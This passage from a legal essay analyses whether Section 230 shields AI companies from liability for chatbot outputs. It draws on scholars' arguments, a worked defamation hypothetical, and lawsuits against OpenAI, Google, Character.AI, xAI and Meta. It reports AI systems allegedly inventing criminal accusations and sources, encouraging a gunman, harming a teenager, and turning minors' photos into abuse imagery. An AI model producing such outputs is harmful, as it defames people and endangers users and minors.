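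The argument for immunity is stronger when the user supplies the harmful part. Henderson and colleagues noted that people can put examples or new information in a prompt for the model to imitate or reuse, which makes the model more like a platform copying its users' words. Brown quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, as suggesting that courts could treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators," a status without clear precedent. Under Bergmayer's argument, co-creation would be enough to deny the company immunity.

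Miers now thinks liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. That seems fair, but it is a better argument for a new law than for a reading of Section 230, whose definition of a content provider does not mention safeguards.

### From search results to AI summaries

In Gonzalez, Bergmayer argued that showing search results is publishing and that a more sophisticated algorithm does not change this. An AI summary can respond to the same query and draw on the same web pages, so he needs to explain why it is different.

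A company that shows a reader an AI summary is still publishing under the common-law definition Bergmayer used, but the material is now its own. Bergmayer and colleagues wrote in their brief that a service that recommends videos is responsible for any descriptions it writes itself, and a generated summary is a description of that kind. On this reading, the service loses protection where its own words replace those of the source. Bergmayer did not apply the brief's example to AI summaries, but it extends easily to them.

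It also answers part of Miers's more recent objection. At the Cato conference, she said that AI ranks and curates other people's content and edits it without changing the meaning, and that a blanket exclusion would put these "classically protected activities" at risk. Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026) reports her warning that the damage could extend well beyond chatbots. Bergmayer's reading should still protect a search engine that uses an LLM only to rank its results, because the results remain other people's pages. He is less careful on this point in his post than in his brief, writing in the post that Section 230 does not protect "generative AI in general."

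They differ on editing. Hendrix asked Miers about search engines that automatically rewrite video headlines. Miers imagined YouTube giving one of her own videos a defamatory title, and said YouTube might have contributed materially to the harm because the title changed the video's meaning. So for Miers, protection depends on whether the edit preserves the original meaning. Under the rule in the Gonzalez brief, YouTube would be responsible for any title it wrote. The two rules give different results when a libelous video gets a new title that accurately repeats the libel.

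Batzel does not decide between them, since a summary keeps the original's message but not its form. The snippet cases are less helpful to AI companies than Miers suggested. She described Google's snippets as summaries, as did Henderson and colleagues, but Volokh described them as quotations and cited the Sixth Circuit's statement that Google was "reproducing" the text. If Volokh is right, O'Kroley protects excerpts and has little bearing on newly written summaries.

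### Four outputs about one person

Suppose a local news site publishes a false article saying that Ana Ruiz, an accountant, stole from a client. A chatbot could quote the article, paraphrase it, invent a different accusation, or write a false accusation that a user dictated. The table gives each writer's likely view on whether Section 230 would protect the AI company in each case, though none of them discussed this example. "Stated" means the writer gave a general rule covering the output, and "inferred" means the answer follows from other things the writer said. Even if Section 230 did not apply, Ruiz would have to prove defamation.

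| Output | Bergmayer | Miers in 2023 | Miers in 2026 | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation with a link | Protected (inferred) | Protected (stated) | Protected (inferred) | Protected (stated) |
| Accurate paraphrase of the false article | Not protected (stated) | Protected (stated) | Probably protected (inferred) | Probably protected (inferred) |
| Invented accusation | Not protected (stated) | Probably protected (inferred) | Not protected (stated) | Not protected (stated) |
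| False accusation dictated by the user | Not protected (stated) | Protected (stated) | Unclear (inferred) | Protected if the chatbot adds nothing harmful (inferred) |

The quotation is the easiest case because Bergmayer's answer follows from his treatment of search results. A misleading excerpt could change that answer. If the article's next sentence said that the police had cleared Ruiz and the chatbot left that out, the company would have the same problem as the company whose system misquoted the advice on seizures.

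The paraphrase matters most for AI search. Bergmayer would let Ruiz sue both the news site and the AI company, while EFF would probably let her sue only the site. The entry for Miers in 2026 is uncertain because she has called AI companies partial creators of their chatbots' speech but has also defended editing that preserves meaning.

Under the 2023 version of Miers's argument, a user who typed only "Who is Ana Ruiz?" would, oddly, be the provider of the invented accusation, even though he had never heard it before. Miers's own exception for changes in meaning already suggested the opposite, and by 2026 she, Bergmayer and EFF had reached the same conclusion.

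Bergmayer's published view is weakest when the user dictates the accusation, and Public Knowledge's later exception for explicit requests would presumably cover that case. The material contribution test also favors the company, since the user supplied the falsehood and Ruiz can sue the user. That changes if the user asks for a more convincing version and the company's chatbot adds a sum of money and an imaginary police report. A court would then have to decide how much these new false details added to the harm.

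## What courts and Congress have done about AI outputs

As of December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes. In February, Baughman (2026) wrote in *Defamation by chatbot* that no court had "explicitly extended" Section 230 to generative AI outputs. Baughman represents a man who is suing Google over its chatbot, but later rulings are consistent with that statement. Chatbot companies have mostly defended themselves on other grounds, and the Section 230 rulings closest to the question concern Meta's AI tools for advertisers.

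### False accusations

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over the embezzlement story ChatGPT had produced for the journalist Fred Riehl. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. The court found that ChatGPT's warnings would have kept any reasonable person from taking the story as fact, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). It also found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers ruled out negligence and actual malice. Actual malice, which public figures have to prove, means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) points out that OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but chose to rely on ordinary defamation law instead.

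Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and Baughman's client, has done better against Google, though his case is at a much earlier stage. His complaint lists 22 statements generated by Google's AI between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of assault and pleaded guilty after a shooting. He says the AI also made up its sources. He had complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot in 2023, and wrote to Google's legal department twice in the two weeks before the first of the 22 statements.

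In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google sought dismissal by arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to anyone else or actual malice. It did not base its request on Section 230. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court rejected all three arguments. At that stage, Delaware judges accept the plaintiff's allegations and ask only whether success is possible. Adams therefore credited two "admissions" that Starbuck says he got from the AI: that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. A chatbot that invents criminal records could also have invented these admissions. The letters to Google's lawyers look more useful to Starbuck, since they may show that people at the company knew about the problem and did nothing.

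Google relied on the Walters decision, but Adams noted that the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence. The Delaware court did not yet have evidence of what warnings Google's users saw. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood and later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

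In Wolf River Electric v. Google, a Minnesota solar company alleges that a Google AI Overview showed potential customers a false claim that the state attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. The company says this claim appeared nowhere on the internet, including in the sources Google cited, Baughman writes. If that is right, Google cannot say it was repeating someone else's accusation, and Bergmayer, Miers and EFF would all say Section 230 does not protect Google. The case was still pending in February 2026.

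### Harmful conversations and images

Garcia v. Character Technologies concerns a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. The plaintiffs argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but a federal judge in Florida wrote that the company had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." In 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the claims, finding it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care. The company had not raised Section 230, according to a person interviewed by Fortune (2025).

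Calling the chatbot a product helps plaintiffs get around both the First Amendment and Section 230. If Bergmayer is wrong and Section 230 does cover chatbot text, the label may not be enough, since courts look past the name of a claim, as he argued in Gonzalez. A claim that a chatbot said terrible things to a child depends heavily on what it said, unlike a claim that the company failed to check users' ages.

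OpenAI has taken a similar approach in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A suit against Elon Musk's company xAI may lead a court to decide whether Section 230 covers AI outputs. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that xAI's chatbot, Grok, turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026). In such a case a user may have supplied the photograph and asked for the alteration, so xAI has a better argument than Google has in Wolf River that the harmful idea came from someone else, although Grok would still have made the image.

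### Why companies leave the defense out

Tran thinks AI companies have good reason not to test Section 230 when they can win a case another way. They want courts to treat outputs as speech protected by the First Amendment, and also to treat the companies as services carrying other people's information. A company that asks a court to rule on Section 230 might lose both protections. Tran may overstate how much the two depend on each other. Section 230 applies to "information," so a ruling that chatbot text is not constitutionally protected speech would not automatically settle whether Section 230 covers it.

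The two defenses are also hard to combine, because a company that claims First Amendment protection for its own expression will find it awkward to say that the same sentences came from somebody else. Defendants can argue in the alternative, but a judge may notice the inconsistency. Crowell & Moring warn that a company could even fail on both defenses. They cite an August 2026 ruling in which a California federal judge refused to treat social media feeds as the platforms' own speech, calling them "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." That reasoning should help a feed under Section 230, since it treats the material as other people's, but it offers less help to a system that generates something new.

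The absence of a Section 230 defense is therefore weak evidence for Bergmayer's reading. The companies' lawyers may expect to lose on it, but they may equally have had safer arguments or wanted to avoid a precedent. A defendant also concedes little by not raising an argument. In its motion in the Starbuck case, Google assumed that an AI output can be defamatory, but only for that motion, which left the question open for later.

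### Meta's advertising tools

Meta has raised Section 230 as a defense in disputes over fraudulent advertisements, but two federal trial judges in Northern California have refused to dismiss cases on that basis.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements that used his name and likeness to promote cryptocurrency scams. A state court dismissed his first complaint in 2022, mainly under Section 230. He amended it, and Meta moved the case to federal court. There, he alleged that Meta's software took basic material from the scammers and determined how the finished advertisements looked, partly by using generative AI. In June 2024, Judge P. Casey Pitts found a factual dispute about whether the tools had contributed to what made the advertisements illegal.

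Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara, thought Pitts had been too generous. In his blog post *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, he pointed out that the complaint did not clearly explain how the tools worked, and compared the case with Goddard v. Google, where Google kept its Section 230 protection despite suggesting changes to advertisers. That is a fair criticism of the 2024 complaint. But in August 2026 Pitts sanctioned Meta for failing to preserve data about its tools, which he said any reasonable social media company would have known to be central to Section 230. Where Meta lacks complete records for an advertisement, the court will presume that the version people saw included the alterations Meta's tools created for it.

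Bouck v. Meta is closer to a chatbot case. Scammers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups, then persuaded them to buy nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company. The victims alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images for advertisements. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg described an experiment by a Reuters journalist who asked the tool for an advertisement offering "10% weekly returns." The tool repeated that phrase but also wrote new lines, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta," according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

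Bouck is the closest a court has come to endorsing Bergmayer's argument. Seeborg did not treat the scammer as the sole author for having written the prompt, an approach Miers had once proposed for ChatGPT. On the same day, he dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, a case about similar scams, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Bergmayer had made nearly the same distinction between recommending a video and writing a description of it. Goldman read Bouck as suggesting that Section 230 does not cover newly created output but may still cover material a model repeats word for word. That reading does little to settle whether Section 230 covers an accurate paraphrase of a false article.

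Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, object that a court should regard a generative tool as neutral because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers and its output depends on what they type. But the journalist had not typed the sentence about living paycheck to paycheck, and the fact that a tool works the same way whatever its user's motives does not establish who wrote its words. They argue more persuasively that Seeborg could have found that Meta materially contributed to the advertisements without calling it their creator, a label that could expose Meta to claims that require no proof of intent, such as some false advertising claims. They also note that the ruling binds no other court and rests on allegations that Seeborg had to assume were true.

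Seeborg still dismissed Bouck in June 2026, under a federal securities law that bars certain state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy shares. Meta argued that the theory that had defeated its Section 230 defense now required dismissal, because it meant the plaintiffs were suing over Meta's own false statements. Seeborg agreed, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. Bergmayer had said after Gonzalez that plaintiffs still need a valid claim even when Section 230 doesn't block their suit.

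### Appeals and the cost of being sued

In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states changed how much Section 230 helps a company that loses an early ruling. The case involved thousands of suits accusing Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. The trial judge had dismissed some claims under Section 230 but not others, and Meta appealed at once. A party normally has to wait until a case ends to appeal, but there is a narrow exception for rulings that no later appeal can effectively correct. The exception covers some immunities that protect a defendant from standing trial at all.

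Judge Jacqueline Nguyen of the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit." Meta had relied on a clause providing that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. It argued that the clause had to protect companies from the suit itself, because the next words also rule out liability. Nguyen answered that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe, and she read the clause as making Section 230 override conflicting state laws. Meta can appeal when the case ends.

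Techdirt editor Mike Masnick argues in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit has removed the law's main benefit, which is ending bad cases before they become expensive. He quotes Kozinski's warning in the Roommates.com decision that websites could otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites." Cope adds in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that Meta can afford these suits, but smaller services cannot and may take down users' posts to avoid them.

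Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, as Seeborg did in Suddeth, and a company can still ask permission for an early appeal, so Masnick's title overstates the change. Meta sought permission in Forrest, arguing that the law on AI advertising tools was too new for the case to go ahead without guidance, according to MediaPost's *Meta Battles Billionaire Over Fake Crypto Ads*. But a company that loses an early ruling and does not get permission may now have to pay for discovery and a trial before an appeals court can rule in its favor. The Tenth Circuit has reached the same conclusion as the Ninth, and Meta has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs.

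The ruling weakens the case for relying on Section 230 to control AI startups' legal costs, which worried Perault. Even if a court agreed that Section 230 could cover chatbots, a startup could not automatically appeal an early loss. A new law meant to control those costs would have to expressly provide protection from suit or allow immediate appeals. The ruling also hurts the small hosts that Bergmayer wants Section 230 to protect, because they face the same wait to appeal when a judge wrongly lets a claim over a user's post go forward.

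### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have removed Section 230's protection against civil claims and criminal charges when the underlying conduct involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

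Masnick objected that the wording would reach ordinary products that include AI features. Suppose someone uses a message board's AI tool to correct the spelling in a libelous post. Under Batzel, minor corrections do not make the board responsible for the post. Under the bill, the victim could argue that the board had lost its protection because the conduct involved generative AI, even though the tool contributed nothing to the libel. Bergmayer's reading would not go that far, because it depends on whose content is at issue. A narrower bill could have denied protection only when the lawsuit was about material the AI generated.

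The bill to exclude AI from Section 230 is weak evidence that the law already covered AI, though a supporter of immunity might argue that Congress would not otherwise need the exclusion. Legislators often write bills to remove doubt, and Nguyen's opinion shows that judges accept some repetition even in enacted laws. The bill would also have changed the law in some respects whichever side is right, since it extended to AI editing and possibly to ranking. Its failure is no stronger evidence, because a senator could oppose it as harmful, badly drafted or unnecessary.

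### Repeal and a national AI law

Other members of Congress have proposed ending Section 230. In 2024 Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Democrat Frank Pallone, the leaders of the House committee responsible for the law, proposed that it expire on a set date unless Congress replaced it. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal it after a delay. Sponsors of such bills hope a deadline will force technology companies to negotiate.

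If Bergmayer is right, repealing Section 230 would not help someone a chatbot falsely accuses, because the law already doesn't protect the company. Repeal would mainly expose services that host other people's posts to liability. Public Knowledge can therefore oppose repeal without contradiction while denying that the law covers normal AI outputs. The group's 2025 proposals would have reformed Section 230 and kept its basic protection.

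The Senate took up the subject again at a hearing on March 18, 2026. According to Tran, one witness warned that without reform, Section 230 could become a "meta law" for AI, setting no rules itself but letting whoever moves fastest set them. In a framework for national AI legislation published two days later, the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws and recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models." States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

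Tran observes that such a law could shield AI companies without anyone having to decide what Section 230 means. The law's effect would depend on what counts as a third party's use. A person uses a chatbot unlawfully by asking it for a libel and then posting it, but not by asking an innocent question and getting an invented accusation. The framework's wording is therefore closer to the exception for explicit requests that Public Knowledge allowed in 2025 than to a general immunity for outputs.

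Minnesota passed a law against AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, with fines of $500,000 per violation for the companies that enable them. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law infringed free speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had waited until just before it took effect to sue, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The judge called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, and xAI gave notice that it would appeal.
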